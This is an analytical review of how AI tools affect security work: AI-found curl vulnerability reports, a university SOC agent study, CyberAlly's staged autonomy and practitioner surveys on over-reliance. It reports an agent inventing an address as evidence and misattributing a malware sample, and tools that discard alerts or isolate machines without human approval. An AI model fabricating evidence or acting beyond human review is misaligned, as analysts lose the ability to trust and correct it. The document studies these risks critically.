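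It is hard to tell how much of AISLE's success came from its staff and how much from its software. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) emphasizes the software, which it describes as an autonomous AI system. Fort co-founded the company and has a product to sell, so Stenberg's praise for its staff is better evidence, and it suggests that people mattered. However, nobody has compared the tool's raw output with what AISLE's engineers chose to send.

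The August batch also shows the danger of trusting a tool that finds nothing. An empty list of findings, like the benign verdicts in Bono's phishing trial, gives people little reason to keep looking. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. A day later, he had 29 findings from AISLE.

Reporters without a company behind them can still do much of the checking. Good reports now often include a reproducer, code that triggers the problem, and Stenberg says a model can write one from a prompt or two. Reporters who run it first can catch an imaginary crash before it reaches the maintainers. Stenberg also wants reports to open with a short paragraph in the reporter's own words. The main benefit may be that reporters have to understand the claim to write that paragraph.

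### Who pays for the checking

Stenberg's slides include an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would cost $128,000 if an engineer spent 30 minutes on each. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, roughly 400 times as much. Contrast sells security products, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but 30 minutes per finding is low compared with the hours to days that Stenberg estimates for curl.

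More accurate reports make each real vulnerability cheaper to find without necessarily reducing the total work:

hours per confirmed vulnerability = hours per report / share of reports confirmed

If each report takes three hours, the team would spend about 10 hours a week on reports at the 2025 rates, or more than 60 hours for each vulnerability it confirmed. At the April 2026 rates, it would spend 19 hours per confirmed vulnerability but 21 hours a week. At ten reports a day, it would need 30 hours every day. The true increase in work is probably steeper because, according to Stenberg, better reports take longer to assess and each confirmed flaw needs an advisory.

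Reporters rarely include a fix, and when they do, maintainers often still have to write their own. OSS-Scanner's email arrived on 5 November, and Stenberg turned its findings into separate issues over several days. By 18 November, the maintainers had reached a first verdict on all 45, but 11 of the reported problems were still unfixed.

Hiring more people would help, but few have the skills, and the team would have to trust anyone it hired with secrets. Stenberg works on curl full time and sells support for it, so not everyone on the project is a volunteer, but some of his teammates give up evenings and weekends. He has also considered charging people to submit reports, which would shift some of the burden to them, but decided that international payments would create more work and that a fee would put off some honest researchers.

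### How far a security team resembles curl

The same shift of work can happen within an organisation. A Tier 1 analyst can paste an alert into an assistant, receive a persuasive account of an attack and escalate it in two minutes. The Tier 2 analyst may then need an afternoon to establish that there was no attack. If managers measure only how quickly Tier 1 clears its queue, the assistant will seem to save time.

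But an employer has more control than an open-source project. It can choose the tool, train the people who use it and require them to attach the searches they ran. It can also add up the hours of both analysts. curl receives output from whatever models strangers use, and it can do little to control those strangers beyond imposing bans and limits. In October, for example, it limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed code changes), partly because some people seemed not to understand the changes their AI agents had written.

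In other ways, the maintainers have the easier job. They can run the same code as often as they like, while a SOC analyst has to reconstruct a past event from records that may be incomplete. The maintainers could also refuse reports for a month, which no SOC can do with alerts. If they wrongly dismiss a real flaw, other people are running similar tools on the same code and may well report it again within days, whereas an intruder may set off only one alert.

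## An assistant built inside a university operations centre

An employer can require evidence with every finding. Researchers at one large university built an agent that attaches this evidence automatically. *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, from September 2026, reports on about fourteen months of fieldwork in the university's SOC, where two doctoral students worked regular shifts as Tier 1 analysts and recorded what slowed the work down.

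The SOC had 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, each working 10 to 20 hours a week, plus two full-time analysts and two managers. The researchers saw that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion. So they built an agent to gather evidence and draft the report, and left the decision to the analyst.

They used the assistant on their own tickets first, then offered it to colleagues for the last four months. Managers gave access only to the more experienced analysts, who were less likely to miss wrong information in a draft. Those analysts chose which tickets to use it on.

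### One alert from retrieval to closure

The paper reproduces an alert from 6 July 2026. A computer on the university network had connected to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that lets outsiders reach a machine with no public address. Students set up such tunnels for ordinary reasons, but attackers also use them to control computers they have broken into.

To investigate a ticket like this, the analyst enters its number and the agent goes through a chain of lookups, each of which depends on the last:

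1. It retrieves the full ticket.
2. It checks the outside address with threat intelligence services, in case someone has reported it as malicious.
3. It searches the SOC's logs for the internal address that made the connection around the time of the alert.
4. It finds out which device held that internal address at the time, because the network reassigns addresses.
5. It looks up the device's registered owner.
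6. It drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with an assessment, the evidence and a recommendation.

The model can change the order or stop early, depending on what it finds. The analyst can see every query and raw response, ask for more, or start again. She then writes the closing report, using as much of the draft as she likes, and takes responsibility for it.

The agent runs on a machine inside the SOC, mostly with a small open model called GLM-4.7-Flash, so the names of students and their devices stay on the university's network. It chooses from a fixed list of read-only functions, so it cannot close a ticket, disable an account or change anything else in the SOC's systems. The researchers argue that a run that goes wrong therefore only wastes an investigation. That is true of the agent's own actions, but if it mistakes an intruder's tunnel for a student's project and the analyst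 agrees, the intruder stays in the network.

Analysts could also edit the agent's written instructions, which set the order of the lookups, when to abandon a line of inquiry and the layout of the report. Some analysts check every outside address first. Others identify the device first and skip those checks if the traffic has an innocent explanation, such as a routine software update. Each analyst could have the agent follow their own method.

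This makes the drafts more useful to the analyst, but it also gives the agent her blind spots. Four of the study's researchers had discussed a similar risk in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that learn from analysts as apprentices do. The paper warns that an agent could reinforce an analyst's biases. If an analyst stops too early, her agent would learn to do the same, and its agreement with her would be little evidence that she was right.

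### What analysts kept and what they changed

The researchers compared the agent's drafts with the closing reports for 108 tickets, dated up to 31 July. Six analysts worked on the tickets, but three of them handled 100 of the 108.

The paper's main result is that the closing report reused the draft's text in 98 of the 108 tickets (91%), in whole in 35 and in part in 63. The median similarity between draft and closing report was 96.7%, but even reports written from scratch scored about 50% because they mentioned the same machines and addresses. Analysts usually either kept nearly all of a draft or rewrote it.

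They accepted the agent's judgement less often. They kept its verdict in 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). In the other 34, they deleted the action it proposed and recommended none. The paper's totals imply the following verdicts:

| Agent's draft | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
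| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of the changes made the verdict less severe. They often had good reason. Of the 26 uncertain cases that they closed as benign, 15 were alerts about Cloudflare tunnels, and the analysts knew how common these tunnels are on a network full of students' own devices. The agent had no tool that provided this information. But analysts using the same reasoning would close the rare alert about an attacker's tunnel, unless they found out who had set it up.

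The researchers consider only one of the seven outright disagreements a clear error by the agent. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a machine's public address. Some malware also uses such services, so the alert included a link to a known malware sample as background. The agent looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the computer, although nothing connected the two. Most of the other disagreements were about how much weight to give a suspicious pattern in traffic from an address with a clean record. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

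The first row of the table is more worrying, because analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. The agent may have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless. But the row would look the same if analysts never questioned a clearance, and professionals in Bono's phishing trial often deferred to wrong clearances.

No independent analyst audited the closed tickets, so the study can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that the analysts had seen the agent's reasoning and so could not independently judge its accuracy. They suggest hiring others to redo some tickets. At 15 minutes each, redoing all 71 that analysts closed as benign would take about 18 hours. Even if all 38 clearances were correct, the agent's true error rate on such verdicts could still be as high as about 8%.

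The researchers checked the drafts for invented evidence and found one case. In a ticket about a tunnel, the agent named an address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. This is evidence only that one analyst was vigilant on one ticket, although the researchers interpret it as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant.

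### Did easy checking earn trust?

At first, the agent described the results of each lookup in words, and analysts were unwilling to accept these descriptions even when they were correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand. In more than four weeks, analysts used the agent on only three tickets.

On 28 May, the researchers added screenshots to the agent's reports. Whenever the agent looks something up, a separate program opens the corresponding page and captures an image. The model can invent a sentence about a search result, but it cannot produce the image because it handles only text. Analysts used the agent on 105 tickets over the next nine weeks, keeping all of its screenshots in 78 and some in another 17. Over the full record, which ran into August, the agent's share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four.

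The researchers conclude that analysts adopted the agent because they could now check its work quickly. This is plausible, and the analysts' earlier complaints support it. But analysts also had to put screenshots in their own reports. A draft saved little work if the analyst still had to visit each page and capture the images herself, whereas a draft that included them was nearly ready to file. Analysts might have welcomed the saved work even if they trusted the agent no more than before.

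A team could test this by giving some analysts links to the live pages and others the screenshots. Both groups could check the evidence easily, but only the group with screenshots would also have their paperwork done. If a lack of trust was the obstacle, both groups should use the agent often.

Other things changed over the same months. Analysts gained experience with the agent and wrote their own instructions, and those who liked it worked more shifts in some weeks than in others. On 17 July, the researchers also offered a new default report layout. How closely the final report matched the draft depended on which instructions the analyst used:

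| Instructions | Tickets | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default with the new layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

Similarity was 24 points higher with the new layout than with the original, although the agent's reasoning and lookups were unchanged. Analysts chose their own instructions, so the tickets may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that reuse depends heavily on whether a draft looks like something the analyst would file. A draft with an incorrect verdict could therefore score as high as a correct one if it used the layout the analyst preferred.

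Screenshots can help an analyst find errors. One analyst saw a screenshot of an empty search result and realised that the agent had searched only one kind of log. A written statement that the search had found nothing would have been much harder to question.

But a screenshot shows only that a page exists and what it contained. A screenshot of the malware sample lookup would have been real but irrelevant to the computer in question. Neither a screenshot nor a link to a log entry shows what the agent left out. In four tickets, an analyst pointed out a missing step, for example by asking whether the agent had also checked Microsoft Defender. She could do so only because she knew the procedure.

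It is hard to know how carefully analysts checked the drafts. They sent the agent a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets, though they could have read the evidence in the others without leaving a record. They added at least one image of their own to 51 reports, which is the best sign of independent work. Some of these images may have filled gaps the analyst noticed, but others may have been routine.

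The circumstances also encouraged caution. The analysts were experienced, the agent's developers worked beside them and answered their questions, and the SOC had not officially approved the agent, so the analysts used it at their own risk. The researchers recognise that trust might change if managers endorsed it. Near the end of the study, the analyst who had used the agent most said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", using the researchers' name for the agent. If this is literally true, the analyst will check wrong drafts against independent judgement less often each month.

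### How much time did it save?

The researchers estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time on each ticket. The SOC had no record of how long tickets took by hand, so the comparison depends on what the analysts estimated before they began using the agent:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Estimated time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
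| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for an unfamiliar case |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine case, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

For A3, this is a time saving of about half. A2 saved half if the tickets would have taken 20 minutes by hand, but almost nothing if they would have taken 10. A5 may have saved up to 31% on complex tickets, but would have taken more than twice as long on routine ones as by hand. These estimates depend on which tickets they chose, and nobody recorded how hard those tickets were.

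The recorded times include periods when an analyst turned to another alert or went home, so the working time with the agent was probably shorter than these medians, which makes a saving more likely. But the 30% to 50% range relies on interviews in which A2 reported saving half the time, A3 about 40% and A5 ten minutes per ticket. Self-reported savings tend to be too high, as they were in the Copilot trials.

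A2 also said that the agent left more time to study the ticket in depth. If so, analysts might be handling tickets better as well as faster, but checking that would again require an audit.

### A similar project in a company

Hahn and colleagues used the same approach in a multinational company. Two doctoral students joined its SOC remotely for six months in 2025 and built tools with the staff. Eighteen staff members took part, including the head of security. Two senior researchers, Xinming Ou and Daniel Lende, worked on both studies, so the company project is not an independent test of the university's results.

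The students built three tools:

- A query builder turned an analyst's request into a search of the company's logs.
- An asset discovery tool looked for devices that had stopped reporting to the security system and drafted emails to their owners.
- A root cause tool turned the records of an incident into a report on what had happened and why.

The first query builder disappointed analysts. Its examples came almost entirely from a vendor's website, and analysts had nowhere to enter an alert's details, so it filled searches with generic or invented values. The students added a box for log data, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute searches from their own work. Analysts then used the tool more and complained less. Missing information had caused much of the hallucination, and the team could supply it without a better model.

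The root cause tool had an instruction to write "Not available in provided data" rather than guess, which makes gaps in the data visible when the model follows the instruction.

Before making a tool's output part of their routine, analysts considered how much work it would take to check, whether they could quickly compare it with what they already knew, and whether similar inputs gave consistent results. These tests are sensible, but a tool could pass all three and still make the same mistake every time.

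The company study has even less evidence about accuracy than the university one. It consists mostly of observations and comments, with no count of wrong outputs and no comparison with unaided work. Some of the praise is also a reason for caution. A new recruit reported regularly starting investigations with the root cause tool to get an approach and understand what caused the alert. Another analyst said the tool "helps with things I don't know". The university's managers had kept the agent away from inexperienced analysts because they are the least able to notice an error.

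The company also limited what its tools could do on their own. Its AI governance team had not approved the asset discovery tool to query internal systems automatically, so analysts still supplied the data by hand, which removed much of the benefit. To get approval, the students had to show that the access was secure, and a good record of accuracy would not have been enough.

### CyberAlly and autonomy that grows with a record

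CyberAlly is an assistant whose designers propose giving it more autonomy as it proves reliable. *CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that ran in a cyber range, a simulated network for training. The range imitated a shipping port, which one team attacked and another defended. CyberAlly filtered the alerts, then used GPT-4o and a database of past and current events to explain the remaining ones and suggest responses. Defenders read its messages in Slack and decided whether to open a ticket.

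In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) set out five levels of autonomy and used CyberAlly as their case study:

| Level | What the tool does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the work |
| 1 | Scores alerts and suggests actions | Check and decide |
| 2 | Prepares actions and does routine steps | Approve the important ones |
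| 3 | Acts alone on defined tasks | Supervise and handle exceptions |
| 4 | Runs nearly everything | Set policy and audit |

CyberAlly began at Level 1, where defenders checked everything it flagged. After it had classified phishing emails and other alerts accurately, they let it work at Level 2. It later reached a supervised form of Level 3 for some low-risk tasks, in which it could isolate machines and block addresses it classified as malicious. Defenders sometimes had to reverse a block.

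Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy a tool should have:

*A* = 1 − (*aC* + *bR*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* is its risk and *T* is the trust in the tool, all between 0 and 1. The weights are *a* and *b*. Suppose a task has a complexity of 0.8 and a risk of 0.9, and both weights are 0.5. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.58, which is Level 2. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.92, which is Level 4.

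Trust is a weighted average of three things: how well the tool explains itself, how well it has performed, and how low its uncertainty is. Good explanations can therefore make up for poor performance, which is a serious weakness. With equal weights, a tool that scores 1 for explanation and 0.4 for performance, with no uncertainty, would have a trust score of 0.8. On the risky task above, its autonomy would be 0.83, which is beyond the range for Level 3. Experiments have repeatedly found that explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice, so good explanations alone should not increase a tool's autonomy.

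The formula also gives a tool considerable autonomy on simple, low-risk tasks even if nobody trusts it. If complexity and risk are both 0.2 and trust is zero, autonomy is 0.8, or Level 3. Mohsin and colleagues did not estimate the weights from data, and they don't report using the formula to decide when to raise CyberAlly's autonomy level. The formula is better read as an illustration of the idea than as a rule a SOC could apply.

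### What the simulation measured

Mohsin and colleagues report large improvements in the exercises:

| Measure | Before | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were false positives | 70% | 35% |
| Time to investigate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Mean time to respond | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
| Tickets created automatically | 10% | 75% |

The paper does not describe a control group or explain exactly where the earlier figures come from. The developers had also trained CyberAlly on data from five such exercises, so it may have been familiar with the network and the style of attack. Defenders in an exercise know they are under attack, whereas SOC analysts may go weeks without seeing a real intrusion.

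The case study doesn't report how many attacks CyberAlly missed, which makes the fall in false positives hard to interpret. Suppose 30 out of 100 alerts are real. If a filter passes on all 30 along with 16 false ones, 35% of what analysts see is false. A filter that drops ten of the real alerts and passes on the other 20 with 11 false ones would give the same percentage.

Kim and colleagues did test the filter, which is a conventional classifier rather than a language model. Its recall was 0.968 on what appears to be the original data, so it would miss about 3% of suspicious alerts. Recall reached 0.9997 after they added many copies of the malicious alerts to balance the data. If copies of the same alert ended up in both the training and test sets, the classifier was tested partly on alerts it had been trained on, and the higher figure would overstate its recall on new alerts.

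CyberAlly discards alerts without human approval when this filter classifies them as benign, even at Level 1, where people are supposed to check everything. Discarding an alert is the decision most likely to hide an attack. The staged autonomy applies only to the alerts that remain.

The claim that trust grew is also hard to assess. Mohsin and colleagues describe defenders who checked everything at first and later stepped in only when necessary, but they report no measure of trust and no test of whether defenders still noticed errors. Either well-founded trust or complacency could explain the drop in checking.

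Widening a tool's autonomy in steps is still better than granting it all at once, provided that the record used to justify each step includes the tool's serious mistakes. Ordinary use seldom reveals when a tool has wrongly cleared a threat as benign. The university's agent would look ready for more autonomy, with 91% of its drafts reused and none of its benign verdicts overturned, but nobody knows whether it missed any threats.

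A SOC would need to see an agent catch about 300 known attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks. If 2% of tickets are attacks, finding 300 would take about 15,000 tickets with independently confirmed answers. Few SOCs could collect that many from live work, but they could replay old attacks or plant simulated ones. They would also have to keep testing the agent after it starts closing tickets alone.

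## What practitioners report about trust, mistakes and safeguards

Few organisations test their tools so thoroughly. Bromiley (2026) reports in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* that only 25% track their AI's recall. Much of the evidence about mistakes in everyday SOC work therefore comes from asking practitioners, who can describe their worries and safeguards but can report only the mistakes they have noticed.

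### Experience and expectation in 25 interviews

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts and nine were security engineers, who build and maintain detection systems. The rest were managers, chief information security officers (CISOs) and red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. All 25 had used language models. The researchers turned away three volunteers who had not, so the group is probably more interested in the technology than SOC staff in general.

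Many SOCs had only begun to use language models, so participants often described what they expected rather than what they had seen. The researchers labelled each claim as experience or expectation, and the interviewer asked a follow-up question when the difference was unclear. For example, when a CISO described a training assistant that their SOC already ran, the researchers counted the claims as experience, but if the same CISO then discussed a risk that had not yet materialised, they counted that as expectation.

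The paper's summary tables lose some of this distinction because they mark a topic as experience if even one participant had encountered it. The conference's reviewers objected that this can make a finding look better grounded than it is, and the paper includes their objection. The labels on individual statements are more informative.

### Why over-reliance worried them most

Near the end of each interview, the researchers presented five risks: hallucination, bias, over-reliance, leaks of confidential data and model drift, in which a model's performance worsens as circumstances change. Participants rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview, mainly because they thought it could lead to missed attacks.

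The wording may have contributed to this result. The researchers defined over-reliance as "excessive dependence" that may reduce "necessary human oversight", which is hard to call harmless. Over-reliance is also hard to rank against hallucination, since a hallucination usually does damage only when someone acts on it. But participants had raised concerns of their own before they saw the list.

They named seven human causes of over-reliance:

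| Cause | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts with little knowledge of the subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens their ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | Growing trust gradually turns into uncritical acceptance |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less capacity to evaluate an answer critically |
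| Persuasive presentation | A wrong explanation can still be coherent |
| Shared decisions | People feel less accountable when a tool takes part in the decision |

These causes need different remedies. Training may help an analyst who lacks expertise but won't help one who is exhausted. Familiarisation and normalisation are easy to confuse because the analyst stops finding errors in both cases. With familiarisation she can no longer check the output well, while with normalisation she still can but doesn't.

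A SOC manager described how normalisation might happen. People use a model in their private lives, find that it works and begin to trust it. When it also does well at work, they skip a review because that is easier, and later skip another. According to the manager, nobody notices as "habits shift, and in the end, the LLM makes more and more decisions".

The researchers labelled this account as expectation, so it is only a warning about what could happen. However, a few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that people in interviews tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real number may be higher.

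Skipping reviews can also seem safe for a long time. If one output in 200 contains a serious error, an analyst who skips 50 reviews has a 78% chance of letting none through, and if she lets one through, she may never find out.

### Nightly backups mistaken for data theft

The same manager described a real mistake. A model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look much like an attacker copying data out of the network. The model had no information about the backup schedule.

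About half of the participants blamed unreliable output on this kind of missing context. One engineer cited "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Missing context explains the problem with the backups well, but it may not explain every failure. Thurner and colleagues caution that their participants were experts in security rather than language models, and some said they did not understand how the models work.

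Giving the model the backup schedule would probably stop the false alarms, but data theft during the backup window might then look routine. To tell theft from a backup, the model would also need the backups' usual destination and size, and the account that runs them.

Sources also disagree about who is responsible for missing context. Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached* describes a report by Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, and Oliver Rochford, co-founder of Aunoo AI. They argue that when a product disappoints, vendors often blame customers for not being ready for AI. Thurner's participants made a similar criticism of their own SOCs, and they had less reason than vendors to excuse the product. Both accounts could be right, because a SOC may have poorly organised data and a vendor may still have sold it a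 tool that needed better data than most SOCs have.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

Practitioners' worries have shifted from false alarms, which dominated earlier research, to missed attacks. As one CISO put it, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic called their 2022 study of 21 practitioners *99% False Positives*. In 2023, Mink and colleagues studied how 18 practitioners viewed security tools based on machine learning. Thurner and colleagues cite both among studies in which doubts about reliability kept AI adoption low.

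The new worry about missed attacks comes from letting models close alerts. Analysts see every false alarm that a detection rule raises, but when a model closes alerts for them, they no longer see most of those false alarms or any attack that the model wrongly closes. Practitioners could therefore worry more even if the new tools missed no more attacks than the old ones.

The evidence that worries have shifted is limited because it comes from participants' own descriptions and from comparing studies in which different people answered different questions. The earlier research was also less uniform than the CISO suggested. Thurner and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not consider false positives a primary problem.

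Online discussions show some of the same change. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts about language models and security operations from three Reddit forums. In 18 posts, people praised the tools for sorting alerts accurately and removing false alarms. One person described a team that lets a model handle noisy, low-impact alerts and passes only the outliers to people. This saves work, but nobody on the team would routinely see an attack that the model classified as ordinary.

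Most of Thurner's participants thought models should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense if a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. But more false alarms mean more work and fatigue, which participants named as causes of over-reliance. After many false alerts about backups, a tired analyst may dismiss a real one about data theft.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the tool does in response. One analyst thought locking an account by mistake was not a serious problem, because an administrator could unlock it the next day. The manager with the backup alarms worried about a tool isolating an important server or blocking a business partner. A team could therefore set a low threshold for asking a person to look and a much higher one for disruptive actions the tool takes by itself.

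### Safeguards wanted and safeguards used

Participants in almost all the interviews brought up retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a remedy for hallucinations, but only one reported using it. With RAG, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. In a SOC, the documents could include a list of servers, the backup schedule and reports on past incidents.

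That was probably the CISO whose training assistant used RAG to prepare new employees, not to judge alerts. An engineer at another organisation described a knowledge base that junior staff could question through a language model. That also sounds like RAG, so the count may depend on the definition, but it would still be very low.

Thurner and colleagues found similar gaps for other safeguards:

| Safeguard | What participants wanted | What they reported using |
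|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of local documents | Came up in almost all interviews | One participant used it |
| Fine-tuning on security data | Proposed for many problems | Nobody had done it |
| Private hosting, to prevent leaks | Almost all thought it would deal with the risk | 19 of 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOC |
| A second model to check the first | Some proposed it | Still an expectation |
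| Rules about confidential data | Most wanted organisational measures | Some had rules, but one CISO's employees got round them by sending data to private email accounts |
| Human review | Most wanted it | Participants described it as standing practice |

Participants said that SOCs often lacked both the training data and the expertise for fine-tuning. One engineer said that many customers own security products that work badly together, which makes it hard to give a model access to their data. RAG also requires someone to keep the documents current. If a scheduled backup moves to a new server and nobody updates the schedule, the model may again raise a false alarm about the backup and cite the outdated schedule as support.

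The gap leaves human review to catch most errors, and each of the seven causes of over-reliance weakens that review. RAG could reduce the number of errors that reach the analyst, but review would still be necessary. One engineer reasoned that over-reliance would not matter if a model never made mistakes, but even very good models make some, and people tend to check them less than weaker ones.

Some safeguards depend less on an analyst's alertness. Help Net Security reports that Rochford suggests circuit breakers that stop a chain of automated actions when the model's confidence drops, and more than two possible verdicts. A tool could then return a verdict of insufficient evidence instead of choosing between "malicious" and "harmless". A circuit breaker works only if confidence falls when the model is wrong. In the backup case, the model might have been very confident, because the transfers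 fitted the usual description of data theft.

Leaders may also be more likely than their staff to believe that safeguards are in place. In the survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 50% of senior leaders said they had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Only 57 leaders answered, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 percentage points, though Bromiley treats it as a real difference in perception.

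### Do explanations help people check or persuade them?

Many of Thurner's participants wanted a model to give its reasoning and sources so that they could verify its answer. One engineer wanted to check the facts and ask whether a decision made sense. Others had doubts about relying on explanations. An analyst warned that a model's sources are not always reliable, and another engineer said that a model "can provide a persuasive argument even when it is incorrect".

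Both sides have a point, partly because they were talking about different things. A link to a log entry lets an analyst look for herself, while a well-written argument may only give her a reason to agree. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which sources helped people reject wrong answers but ordinary explanations usually did not. Hahn and colleagues also cite a study in which analysts made little use of an explainable AI tool after it was deployed, and the tool did not improve their accuracy.

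Merlin Gillespie, chief technology officer of the security company Cybanetix, says in Help Net Security's article that he has seen teams become unsettled by an AI's conclusion even when the underlying data pointed to something less harmful. He also says that analysts at his company became better investigators by retracing the AI's steps and checking them. These analysts treated the AI's explanation as a list of things to check, whereas the unsettled teams treated it as evidence. Checking takes longer, so managers who want their analysts to improve this way have to leave time for it.

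### How often AI guidance misleads teams

The SANS survey asked 536 IT and security professionals how many times in the past year an AI security tool had given guidance that "led your team in the wrong direction":

| Times in the past 12 months | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1–5 | 23% |
| 6–10 | 20% |
| 11–20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |
| Unknown | 3% |
| Don't use AI | 1% |

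About two-thirds had therefore been misled at least once, and the 9% misled most often averaged at least one such incident every two and a half weeks.

These figures do not show how accurate the tools are, because the survey did not record how often people used them. Suppose one team uses a tool about 12,500 times a year and is misled 25 times, while another uses a tool 250 times a year and is misled five times. The first team reports five times as many mistakes, but it is misled in 0.2% of uses, compared with 2% for the second.

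The figures also don't measure how much harm followed. A wrong direction could waste ten minutes or leave an intruder in the network for a month. The 32% who answered "never" may have had good tools or failed to notice mistakes. About half of the organisations review incidents afterwards, but a review can reveal a tool's errors only if someone has discovered the incident. A better check is to run the AI in parallel with traditional systems and compare the results, which 41% do.

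The share of practitioners reporting significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. More organisations were also using AI, and for more tasks, so they had more chances to see it fail. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the tools got worse.

Only 10% of the respondents were SOC analysts, so the survey describes security and IT work more broadly. Several of its sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and Swimlane, sell AI security products (SANS, 2026). Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst for SOCs. These companies have little obvious reason to exaggerate how often AI fails, although some might benefit from selling remedies.

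### Why confidence is not detection

The results of a survey by Swimlane, which sells security automation, sound much more reassuring. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Swimlane polled 500 security professionals and leaders at American and British organisations that use AI. 92% of respondents were confident that they could identify an "incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation".

Analysts cannot easily judge how well they catch wrong recommendations. Suppose an analyst receives ten wrong recommendations in a year, notices six and follows the other four without learning that they were wrong. She remembers six successes and no failures, so she may feel very confident. Her detection rate is 60%, but only someone who knows the correct answers can calculate it. When Bono planted wrong clearances in a phishing trial, 46% of the analysts who saw them missed the attack.

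The SANS result is another reason for doubt. About two-thirds of respondents could remember AI guidance leading their team in the wrong direction, and in those cases somebody probably failed to spot the mistake at first. The two surveys asked different people, and someone who is good at spotting errors can still miss a few, so the results don't contradict each other. But the 92% measures self-confidence, not the success rate. The question also included incomplete recommendations, and omissions are especially hard to notice.

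In Swimlane's survey, 48% of respondents said they would rely on their own judgement if a recommendation conflicted with the evidence or could disrupt the business. The others might ask a colleague or investigate further rather than follow the tool. Analysts have to look at the evidence to notice that a recommendation conflicts with it.

In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, Bromiley advises analysts to learn where a particular tool tends to fail and to check its output more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. He thinks courses can teach people about common failures but not calibration, which he describes as "how much doubt a given output has earned". For that, he recommends practice in a setting where mistakes do little harm. Old incidents with known answers would suit this well, because analysts would find out which errors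 they had missed.

### What SOCs have deployed

Estimates of how many organisations use AI in security vary enormously, mainly because they count different things:

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner's 2025 estimate, cited by Chuvakin and Rochford | Adoption of AI agents for SOCs | 1–5% |
| Prophet Security's survey of 250 people | Organisations running AI in their SOC | 40% |
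| SANS survey of 536 people | Organisations using AI in their security strategy | 78% |
| Swimlane's April 2026 survey of 500 people | Organisations that have deployed both AI and automation | 87% |

The Prophet figure comes from *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), and the last figure comes from Swimlane (2026). An organisation could reasonably count as an AI user in the SANS survey if its staff use ChatGPT to write scripts, even if it has no agent that investigates alerts. The SANS sample also leaves out much of the market. According to its description, every respondent's organisation was using AI or planning to, although the results include 4% with no plans to adopt it.

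Of those using AI, 27% described their deployment as mature production, 11% called it mission-critical, and 7% said it ran with very little oversight. Together, 45% chose an answer that suggests more than a trial or an optional extra. Bromiley calls most deployments shallow, basing this on the 27% figure.

The Reddit posts give a better idea of how people use the tools. Of the posts that mentioned a use, 43% were about triage and incident response. But among the uses people described for tools they had adopted, scripts and database searches made up 28%, reports and documentation 26%, and triage and incident response only 18%. Nath and colleagues suggest that analysts first adopt models for tasks they control and can easily check.

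Only five posts described leaving whole classes of routine work to a model. In one, a self-described CISO said the system isolated machines and disabled suspicious accounts by itself. The researchers could not verify anyone's job or employer, and one person can write several posts, so these counts do not measure the share of SOCs that work this way. The posts also end in September 2025, before the newest tools appeared.

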